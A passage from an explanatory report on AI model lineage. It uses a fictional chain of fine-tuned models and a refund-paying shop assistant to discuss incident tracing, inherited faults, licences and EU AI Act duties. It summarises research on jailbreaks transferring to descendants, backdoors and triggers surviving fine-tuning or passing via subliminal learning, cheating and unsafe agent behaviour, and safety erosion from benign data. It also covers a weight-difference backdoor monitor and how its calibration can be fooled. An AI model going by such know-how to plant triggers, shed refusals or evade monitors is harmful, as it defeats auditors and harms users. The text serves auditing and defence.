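| Where Kestrel sent the request | Kestrel | Mossbank's copy and Nordrack's model are both suspects |
| The deployment that handled r-5571 | Nordrack | Any version that Nordrack was running could have answered |
| The hash of the weights loaded in d-204, with dates | Nordrack | `alder-shop` could mean the June or the July weights |
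| The manifest and parents for b3f09a52 | Tillwise | The exact checkpoint is known, but not its ancestry |
| Instructions, tool versions and settings at 15:42 | Kestrel | A rerun may not reproduce the refusal, and the wrong party may get the blame |

Three companies hold these entries, and each decides how long to keep them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. If Kestrel deleted its logs after 30 days, the conversation would have disappeared on 13 November, a week before the complaint. The deployment entries contain no customer data and take up little space, so there is little reason to delete them.

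Somebody also has to keep the weights, because nobody can rerun a model from its hash alone. Providers retire old models, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 includes fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. Someone replied that the notice named the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the dated snapshot behind it, which left developers unsure whether the snapshot would be retired too.

If Parcel Desk had run on GPT-6 Astra, Kestrel could have logged the model's name and the time of the request, but only OpenAI could have traced it any further. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators of serious incidents secure access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, on the developer's premises if necessary. Kestrel is unlikely to get that access for an incident involving 1,900 kroner.

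## What can a safety auditor learn from a model's ancestry?

Suppose Kestrel hires an auditor to decide whether Parcel Desk is safe enough to keep paying refunds. Besides the lineage record, the auditor has a list of known faults in Alder-Base and good results from refusal tests that Brevik AI ran on Alder-Chat. The auditor should assume that Alder-Shop-Q4 has its ancestors' faults until someone tests for them, but shouldn't assume that their good results still hold, because further training often weakens a model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless.

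Faults carry over from a model to its descendants more reliably than safety does, partly because a fault can involve just one kind of prompt. A descendant keeps misbehaving on that kind of prompt until later training happens to correct it. A safe model must behave well on every prompt anyone might send, so a change almost anywhere in the model can make it unsafe.

### Weaknesses that survive further training

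A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed jailbreaks on several publicly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked best on descendants of the model they were developed on. A simple classifier given only the original model's internal activity could also predict which jailbreaks would carry over, which suggests that the weakness existed before fine-tuning and survived it. An attacker who knows that Parcel Desk descends from Alder-Base could therefore prepare an attack on Parcel Desk without sending it any messages. An auditor who knows this should start by testing Parcel Desk with whatever already works on Alder-Base.

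A 2022 survey, *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models*, stated that a backdoor in a pretrained model can pass to any model made from it and that fine-tuning can't remove it. That claim was too strong. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that fine-tuned models inherit such vulnerabilities about half the time. The figure is old and shouldn't be treated as a probability for Alder-Shop, but it does show that ancestry alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

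Backdoors can survive fine-tuning because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors on its own examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, fine-tuning doesn't directly train against the hidden behaviour. Training meant to remove bad behaviour can miss a backdoor for the same reason. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of deceptive models, found that their hidden behaviour persisted through safety training. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested a detector on several backdoors, including one that follows the *Sleeper Agents* design.

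The auditor also needs to know which model came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that vulnerabilities spread from parent to child but not the reverse, so knowing only that two models are related doesn't show which one is at risk from the other. Once the auditor knows the order of descent, testing each model in the chain can show where a fault entered.

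### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation no weights change hands, so ancestry might seem irrelevant to what a student picks up from its teacher. Experiments on *subliminal learning* show otherwise. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers take a model and tell it in its system prompt that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything else.
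3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the prompt about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, their student model chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. The headline is a student model's advice to a user who was fed up with her husband. That student had learned from a misaligned teacher model, though its training data contained no violence. Cloud and colleagues concluded that safety evaluations may need to examine "not just behavior, but the origins of models and training data".

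They also had a theoretical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's, with d small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jd, where the matrix J holds the effect of each weight on each output. Now let the student start at θ₀ and take one small training step, of size η, to bring its output closer to the teacher's in squared distance. Its weights move by

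s = η JᵀJd,

and the overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the input was about, and it will usually move a little towards it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. (It only ever covered one small step, and real training takes thousands.)

In most experiments, whether a student model picks up its teacher's preferences depends heavily on whether the two share a base. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and vice versa, for three animals. None of the preferences transferred. For example, when the OLMo teacher preferred dogs, the Qwen student named dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a Qwen model that hadn't been trained on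 the numbers.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for smaller effects in OLMo and in Pythia, a family of small models whose versions differ in their starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, whose teachers had no preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
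|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore does happen, but it is usually small when the student learns from number lists. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the outside teacher passed on more than a teacher made from the student's own base. These were mostly small models learning to like bears, so it's unclear how much transfer would happen in a commercial distillation. Still, an auditor shouldn't rule out a teacher just because it comes from another family.

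Subliminal learning can occur with full fine-tuning as well as with LoRA adapters, but full fine-tuning needs far more data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked at middling LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each rank, and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. Their explanation is that restricting how freely training can change the model favours simple solutions, and the simple solution here seems to be adopting the teacher's liking for cats.

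An auditor who tests a model only under its usual system prompt can miss an inherited trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt, which is below the untrained model's 8.9%.

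A liking for owls or wolves is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that teachers can pass on more worrying traits in the same way. In one experiment, a teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and students from the same base model were then trained on numbers it generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, so they had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that didn't cheat.

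Both of those results relied on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens. When the student trained on the numbers alone, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, and was weaker. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a skill, counting letters, from a Qwen teacher, a Qwen student's score rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored only 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

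*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a product like Parcel Desk. Student agents trained on records of a teacher's work inherited an unsafe preference for certain actions, even though the researchers had kept only safe records and removed the telltale keywords.

Quill therefore matters for safety as well as licensing. Brevik AI trained Alder-Chat partly on Quill's replies, and Quill's owner has never disclosed what Quill was built from. If Quill began as a copy of Alder-Base, the two models share an ancestor, and Alder-Chat could have picked up Quill's quirks from replies that look ordinary. This is less likely because Brevik had only the text of the replies and trained all the weights rather than an adapter. The auditor still can't rule it out, so a lineage record that names a teacher should also name the teacher's base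 or state that it is unknown.

### Safety training that does not survive

In a typical case, *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal substances. Its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who tested only its medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

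Far fewer than 8,000 examples can be enough. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. A filter for toxic content won't catch such data because none of it is toxic. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that take speech, where a selected subset of harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%.

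*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) lists several proposed explanations for why safety training is so easy to damage. One is that much of the training is shallow and acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. If so, a few hundred examples in which the model always starts by helping could undo a good deal of it. Another is that a model stays safe only within a certain region around its weights, and quite small changes to the weights can move it outside that region.

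The damage varies widely between models. Han and Takahashi compared public models from Hugging Face with related instruction-trained models on 15 benchmarks. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 4.9 points of safety on average. But one of the eight is Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-trained model's parent, which never had the safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and most of that comes from a single model that lost 14. One fine-tune was 6 points safer than the original. The four Qwen fine-tunes lost no safety on average. A Llama model labelled "Abliterated", which normally means someone has deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points, which is a reason to be careful with the scores themselves.

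Medical models have had the most head-to-head tests, and the results conflict. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical ethics in Japanese conversations, scored Qwen3-8B at 5.60 for safety and a medical fine-tune of it at 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-weight version, from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), another medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on all six safety measures. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found fewer violations in seven of them. Within Google's MedGemma family, the 4-billion-weight model did worse than its counterpart, while the 27-billion-weight model did better.

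*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that adapter-style training could preserve, weaken or improve safety, depending on the method and the base model. Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama best preserved its safety. An auditor who knows the base model therefore has only a rough idea of how worried to be about a descendant.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe through *emergent misalignment*, in which a model learns one narrow bad habit and starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. The standard example is a model that became broadly malicious after its developers fine-tuned it to write insecure code. Tillwise's support transcripts could conceivably have a similar effect if they included staff who misled customers about their rights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before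 such training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. The parent model therefore contains some information about how the child will go wrong, but an auditor can't get it from an ordinary safety report.

So Kestrel's auditor can use Brevik's refusal tests on Alder-Chat as a baseline. The auditor can repeat the same questions on Alder-Shop-Q4, and a large drop on any of them suggests that Tillwise or mossbank introduced the problem. The earlier results can't replace a test of Alder-Shop-Q4. A bad result for the parent is more useful than a good one because it gives the auditor a specific fault to look for, though later training may have fixed it.

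An auditor who reruns the tests should give parent and child the same questions, with the same settings and grader, and repeat the tests several times. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that scores shifted, often substantially, with the temperature and even with the random seed of the training run. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that the choice of test questions and grading model can change the conclusion. If the auditor compares Brevik's published score with a new score for Alder-Shop-Q4, the difference could easily come from the test set-ups rather than the models.

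### Comparing a model with its base

If the auditor has both sets of weights, subtraction is another option. Take one weight matrix from the fine-tuned model and the same matrix from its base:

ΔW = W_child − W_base.

ΔW contains only what the fine-tuning changed. Tillwise never published its adapter, but subtracting Alder-Chat from Alder-Shop gives it back, apart from rounding.

Zhong and Raghunathan use ΔW to catch backdoors as they fire. Their method works in four steps:

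1. Split each ΔW into directions, ordered by size, with a singular value decomposition: ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vectors uᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the main ways in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output.
2. Keep the top 20 directions for each of two matrices in every layer.
3. Run ordinary traffic through the model and record, for each direction, the highest and lowest similarity between it and the model's internal activity.
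4. Flag any later prompt or reply that falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or see the training data. False alarms also become rarer with use. If all the traffic is ordinary, the chance that the nth prompt sets a new high or low along any one direction is about 2/n, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% after about 256,000 prompts.

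In eight of nine test set-ups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the replies in which someone had used the trigger, with false alarms under 1%. It flagged only 67% in the ninth, where the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary traffic. As this case shows, if someone uses the trigger while the system is still learning what is normal, the system learns to treat the backdoor's effects as normal too.

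Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the base. On five backdoored models where the full method had caught almost every triggered reply, this version caught 100%, 100%, 45%, 43% and 7%. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary traffic, so 7% is no better than guessing. They suspect that noise from the random starting weights hides the fine-tuning. Subtracting the base removes that noise only if it is the right base. This is the most concrete benefit of a lineage record for an auditor, and it depends on the exact hash. If the auditor subtracted a later version of Alder-Chat by mistake, the difference would mix Brevik's own updates with Tillwise's changes.

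The method also gives a rough idea of what a company trained for. When Zhong and Raghunathan compared Qwen 2.5 with its base, 26 directions related to emoji, against one or two for OLMo and Llama. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Finding no direction for a topic is weaker evidence that the company didn't train on it, since between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples were about politics and no direction showed it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) applies a related idea to identify traits that a student picked up from unrelated data, using the student's adapter and the base model but not the data. Brevik could try something similar on Alder-Chat to look for traces of Quill.

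Subtracting a parent's weights from its child's cannot reveal a fault they share, because the fault cancels out. Comparing Alder-Shop with Alder-Chat can expose a backdoor that Tillwise planted, but not one that came from Halden, because that backdoor is in both sets of weights. The auditor has to compare each model in the chain with its own parent, and cannot use this method on Alder-Base, which has no parent.

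Knowing a model's base can also help with repairs. Han and Takahashi extract a "safety direction" from an instruction-trained model once and attach it, as a small adapter, to any fine-tune in the same family. On the Llama models, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered them. Safety also improved on Qwen, but with worse side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests. These patches need testing too, because they can make a model less safe. In *SafeTune*, a similar patch applied at full strength left the medical model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests, far fewer than before, and severely lowered its medical score.

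### Tracing a flaw in Alder-Base

On 1 December 2026, Corrin Labs announces that someone planted text in Alder-Base's training data. When a certain nonsense phrase appears in a prompt, the model complies with any request in the rest of the prompt. A customer who knew the phrase might get any refund from Parcel Desk.

Searching down the chain from Alder-Base's hash, 7c1e40b2, returns Alder-Norsk, Alder-Chat, Alder-Shop and Alder-Shop-Q4. The auditor adds the July version of Alder-Shop, which Nordrack runs, and finds two more models on Hugging Face: a copy of Alder-Base under another account and an 8-bit version called Alder-Base-Q8. There are probably others whose uploaders never named a parent.

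| Model | What happened to the weights | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Alder-Base | Nothing | Compare hashes |
| Alder-Base-Q8 | Quantization | Try the phrase on the 8-bit file |
| Alder-Norsk, Alder-Chat, both versions of Alder-Shop | Further training | Try the phrase on each model, in English and Norwegian |
| Alder-Shop-Q4 | Further training, then quantization | Try the phrase on the 4-bit file, with Parcel Desk's instructions and a dummy payment system |

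If a model file has the same hash as one with a known flaw, it is an exact copy and has the same flaw, so the auditor doesn't need to run it. A file with a different hash may still have the flaw, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. The auditor then has to load both files and compare the weights.

Quantizing Alder-Base rounds its weights, which probably leaves the backdoor in place, so the auditor should treat Alder-Base-Q8 as faulty unless a test shows otherwise. The test has to use the 8-bit file, since small changes to the weights can sometimes change the model's behavior.

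**Further-trained models.** The record can't show whether these models still have the backdoor. Halden's Norwegian text may have overwritten it, or left it working only in English. Each model needs its own test, both with and without its usual system prompt, because the wolf-loving Qwen's preference disappeared completely under the wrong system prompt. The auditor should first try the test prompts on Alder-Base to make sure they set off the backdoor.

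The number of prompts also matters. If the phrase still works 23.5% of the time, as the French backdoor did in the students, 20 prompts have a 99.5% chance of revealing it at least once. But 20 prompts could easily miss a backdoor that works once in a hundred tries. When a test of n prompts finds nothing, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 failures in a row put the rate under 1%, at least for prompts like the ones in the test.

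The search also misses models that learned from Alder's outputs, because it follows only the `parents` field. To find them, the auditor needs to search the `learned_from_outputs_of` field for Alder-Base and its descendants. The auditor should first check any of these models that also started from Alder weights. Comparing weights won't help Kestrel here, because every model in the chain may share the fault. Corrin might be able to make a useful comparison if it kept a checkpoint from before the planted text was added.

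Parcel Desk should be tested first because it can pay out money, even though it is furthest from Alder-Base. Until the tests are done, Kestrel should have a person approve each refund. Sending every conversation to Nordrack instead would not help, because the July weights also descend from Alder-Base.

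## Who owes credit and who is responsible after a model is fine-tuned?

On 19 March 2026, the code-editor company Cursor released Composer 2, a model that works as a coding agent in its editor. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) noted that the launch post gave the model's price and benchmark scores but didn't name its base model.

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer who posts as Fynn worked this out within hours. Fynn routed the Cursor editor's traffic through a proxy, a program that lets its owner read messages on their way to a server, and found requests for a model called `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere makes Cursor, "k2p5" matches Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement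 learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it in Composer 2 too.

An identifier alone wouldn't establish descent under Cisco's definition, but Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi base. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute (the total amount of calculation) behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi.

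Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the parent model and describes how Cursor modified it. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on, among other things, how well they predicted Cursor's internal code. It continued pretraining on mostly code, did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which updated all the weights. It also added layers that make the model run faster. Those layers started from random weights, so they weren't inherited from Kimi K2.5.

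Sources differ on who made the discovery. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees, who had investigated the model themselves, rather than Fynn. After the story broke, Moonshot's Kimi account endorsed the product and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses.

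### What Cursor owed Moonshot

Kimi K2.5 has a permissive MIT licence with one extra clause, which a user quoted in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The clause requires any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it to "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

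Cursor was far below the first threshold, with a little over a million daily users according to The Decoder. The second threshold works out to $240 million a year. Cursor very probably earned more than that, given that investors had valued it at $29.3 billion.

Even so, Cursor may not have broken the licence, because a rights holder can offer the same weights to different people on different terms. If the agreement through Fireworks replaced the public licence, it may have waived the display clause. If it only covered hosting, the clause probably still applied. Moonshot's endorsement suggests the company was satisfied with the arrangement, but it may also have decided not to pursue a breach.

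A lineage record published on launch day would have identified the parent model, its exact version and its public licence, and nobody would have needed a proxy to find them. A customer with a policy on Chinese models could have applied it straight away, and a security team could have started with the known weaknesses of Kimi K2.5. The record wouldn't have shown whether Cursor had to display the Kimi K2.5 name, because that depended on Cursor's revenue and a private contract.

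It also wouldn't have shown how much of the credit belongs to Moonshot. Robinson's quarter is Kimi's share of the computing, which is a poor measure of contribution. Kimi K2.5 is a capable general model even without the three quarters that Cursor added, and without Kimi, Cursor would have had to pretrain a trillion-weight model itself, with the data and expertise that takes, before starting its own training. But users were paying for a coding agent, and Cursor's training specialized the model for that job. There is no obvious way to express each company's credit as a percentage, but naming the parent model doesn't require one.

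Composer 2.5, the next version, also started from Kimi K2.5. Cursor is now also training models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*.

### How licence duties travel down a chain

A model licence gives permission with conditions. Suppose Corrin Labs lets anyone copy and change Alder-Base on certain terms. Brevik AI can choose a licence for its own contribution to Alder-Chat, but it can't release anyone from Corrin's terms because it doesn't own those rights. Kestrel Shoes, at the end of the chain, therefore has to comply with the terms of everyone whose work is still in the weights. In a merge, the conditions of both parents apply, so if either parent's licence is non-commercial, a shop may be unable to use the merged model.

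*Permissive* licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. Developers of large models often write custom licences that require more.

| Licence | Duties when passing on a derivative | Extra terms for large companies |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the copyright notice and the licence | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files | None |
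| Kimi K2.5 | Same as MIT | Display the name "Kimi K2.5" above either threshold |
| Llama 4 | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama", start the model's name with "Llama" | Ask Meta for a separate licence if the company had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out |
| Gemma terms | Include the terms and bind recipients to Google's restrictions on use | None |

A duty that depends on size can go several steps without applying to anyone. If Corrin had used Moonshot's clause, Halden University, Brevik, Tillwise and mossbank would all be too small to have to display anything. A retail chain that earns $50 million a month and downloads Alder-Shop-Q4 would have to display "Alder" in its shopping assistant. It would know this only if all four earlier parties had kept Corrin's licence text with the files, and licence terms often go missing when people republish models.

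The parent's exact version also matters. Under the licence file that Moonshot AI published for the earlier Kimi K2, the name to display is "Kimi K2", not "Kimi K2.5". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the clause to July 2025 and reports that Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has a new licence. If a record gives the parent only as "Kimi", a company can't tell from it what to display, or whether it has to display anything.

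For all of these licences, it is also unresolved whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training algorithm, not a human author, sets the numbers. If it does, Corrin can sue anyone who copies the weights outside its terms, and a lineage record is good evidence of copying. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract and generally binds only those who accepted it. Kestrel got its file from mossbank and may never have accepted Corrin's terms. Corrin would then need evidence of who accepted which terms, which a list of parent models doesn't contain.

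### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act mentions that people may fine-tune such models into new ones, but it doesn't state when those people become providers themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explain when the Commission considers them providers.

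The Commission measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, which brings heavier duties.

Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of this, the Commission uses the ratio of the compute for the modification to the compute for the original model:

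C_mod / C_orig > 1/3.

The ratio has a simple interpretation. Training a language model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves N unchanged, so it cancels out:

C_mod / C_orig ≈ 6N·D_mod / 6N·D_orig = D_mod / D_orig.

A modifier therefore becomes a provider if it trains on more than about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. The Commission chose a ratio roughly because the same additional data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed compute threshold would have treated the two differently.

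Suppose Corrin trained Alder-Base, which has 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. That would take about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for Alder-Base to count as a general-purpose model. A modifier would have to use more than 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of training, to become a provider. If Halden trained on 50 billion tokens of Norwegian text, it used about 0.3% of the original compute, which is about a hundredth of the threshold. Brevik and Tillwise used far less, and mossbank's quantization involved no training. By this measure, Corrin is the only provider of a general-purpose model in the chain.

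Halden can do this calculation only if it knows how much compute Corrin used or can estimate it. If it can't, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of the relevant cut-off:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't

For Alder-Base, the fallback is roughly 700 billion tokens, about a seventh of the true threshold of 5 trillion. The fallback is nearly always stricter, because a model usually has to exceed the cut-off to be in its category. A lineage record that includes the parent's training compute could therefore spare a modifier some legal duties. None of the formats covered earlier includes training compute in the link to a parent.

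A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. It needs technical documentation of the changes, plus a copyright policy and a public summary of training content for the data it added. An authority that wants the whole history of a modified model therefore has to combine files from at least two companies. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

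Compute is a reasonable proxy for new capabilities but a bad one for lost safety. Studies have found that fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, which takes a negligible share of the original compute, can badly damage a model's refusals. The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the one-third ratio is only an "indicative criterion" for a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. By that wording, a company that stripped a model's safety training with little compute would not become a provider.

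Long chains are another weak point, because the guidelines describe one modifier and one original model. Suppose four companies train a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the compute behind the version it received. The final model has 1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9 times the compute of the first, but no company added more than a third of the compute behind the version it received. If "original model" means the first in the chain, the second company is already a provider, because it added 39% of that model's compute. Under either reading, a regulator would need the lineage and the compute at every step to notice what had happened.

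### What changed in 2026

The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. The main change to the Act was the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation published in July. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it postpones the rules on high-risk systems and makes several other changes, none to the rule on modifiers. (Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's text has the 2025 date.) CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports a further FAQ from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. According to the FAQ, a modifier's duties may depend on its operational control over the resulting system as well as on the extent of the modification.

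Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The 10²⁵ threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were about to pass it and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would also raise the fallback threshold for those who modify models with systemic risk.

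### Is Cursor a provider?

Robinson's figure puts Composer 2 well over the line. If a quarter of the compute came from the base and three quarters from Cursor, then

C_mod / C_orig = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3,

which is nine times the threshold of 1/3. By this measure, Cursor is the provider of a new general-purpose model and not just a company that uses Moonshot's.

The result depends on several assumptions. The safest is that Robinson's figure of one quarter for the base model's share of the compute is about right. If that share is b, the ratio of the remaining compute to the base's is (1 − b)/b, which falls to 1/3 only when b reaches three quarters, so Robinson would have to have the proportions backwards for the ratio to be that low. The calculation also assumes that the quarter is a share of all the compute, as VentureBeat and eWEEK reported, whereas The Decoder reported it as a share of the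 pretraining.

The ratio also depends on which of Cursor's operations count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its compute attempting tasks, and the updates are then calculated from the attempts' scores. It's debatable whether the attempts contribute directly. Even if they don't, the ratio would fall to a third only if they made up eight ninths of Cursor's compute.

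Cursor's best argument is probably that Composer 2 isn't general-purpose. The Commission exempts models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, regardless of their compute. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model only on code and that it wouldn't be able to write poems or help with taxes, which someone could test by asking it for a poem. But Composer 2 began as a general model, and Cursor's "code-dominated" training didn't necessarily remove its other abilities. The Commission also counts code as text, and writing software involves a much wider range of tasks than transcription.

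The remaining assumption is that Cursor offers the model in the EU. Composer 2 launched after 2 August 2025, so the duties would apply at once, while older models have until August 2027 to comply. Composer 2 can't use the open-source exemption from documentation duties, because Cursor hasn't released its weights.

Moonshot's claim to that exemption is less clear. The Commission accepts licences that require attribution but rejects those with restrictions that begin above a certain number of users. Moonshot's clause does both, since it requires attribution only above a certain number of users. After some people called the clause incompatible with the definition of open source, Stef asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list for its opinion in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. The Commission's example of a forbidden term is a requirement that large companies obtain a further licence. Meta's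 licence has this requirement but Moonshot's doesn't, so Moonshot should probably qualify on this point.

Composer 2 could count as a model with systemic risk even if Kimi K2.5 doesn't. To apply the 10²⁵ test, the Commission adds the compute used to train any weights a developer started from. On Robinson's figure, Composer 2's total is four times that of Kimi K2.5, so it passes 10²⁵ if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Only 32 billion of Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights are active for any one token, so by the 6ND formula it would reach that amount after training on about 13 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a model of this class. If Kimi K2.5 still stayed below 10²⁵, Cursor, which borrowed the base, would have heavier duties than Moonshot, which built it.

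The Commission treats distillation differently. When applying the 10²⁵ test, a developer must count the compute that generated its private synthetic data, but not the compute that trained the teacher model. If Cursor had trained a new model from scratch on text generated by Kimi K2.5, the total would have excluded Moonshot's quarter of the compute.

### High-risk systems built on someone else's model

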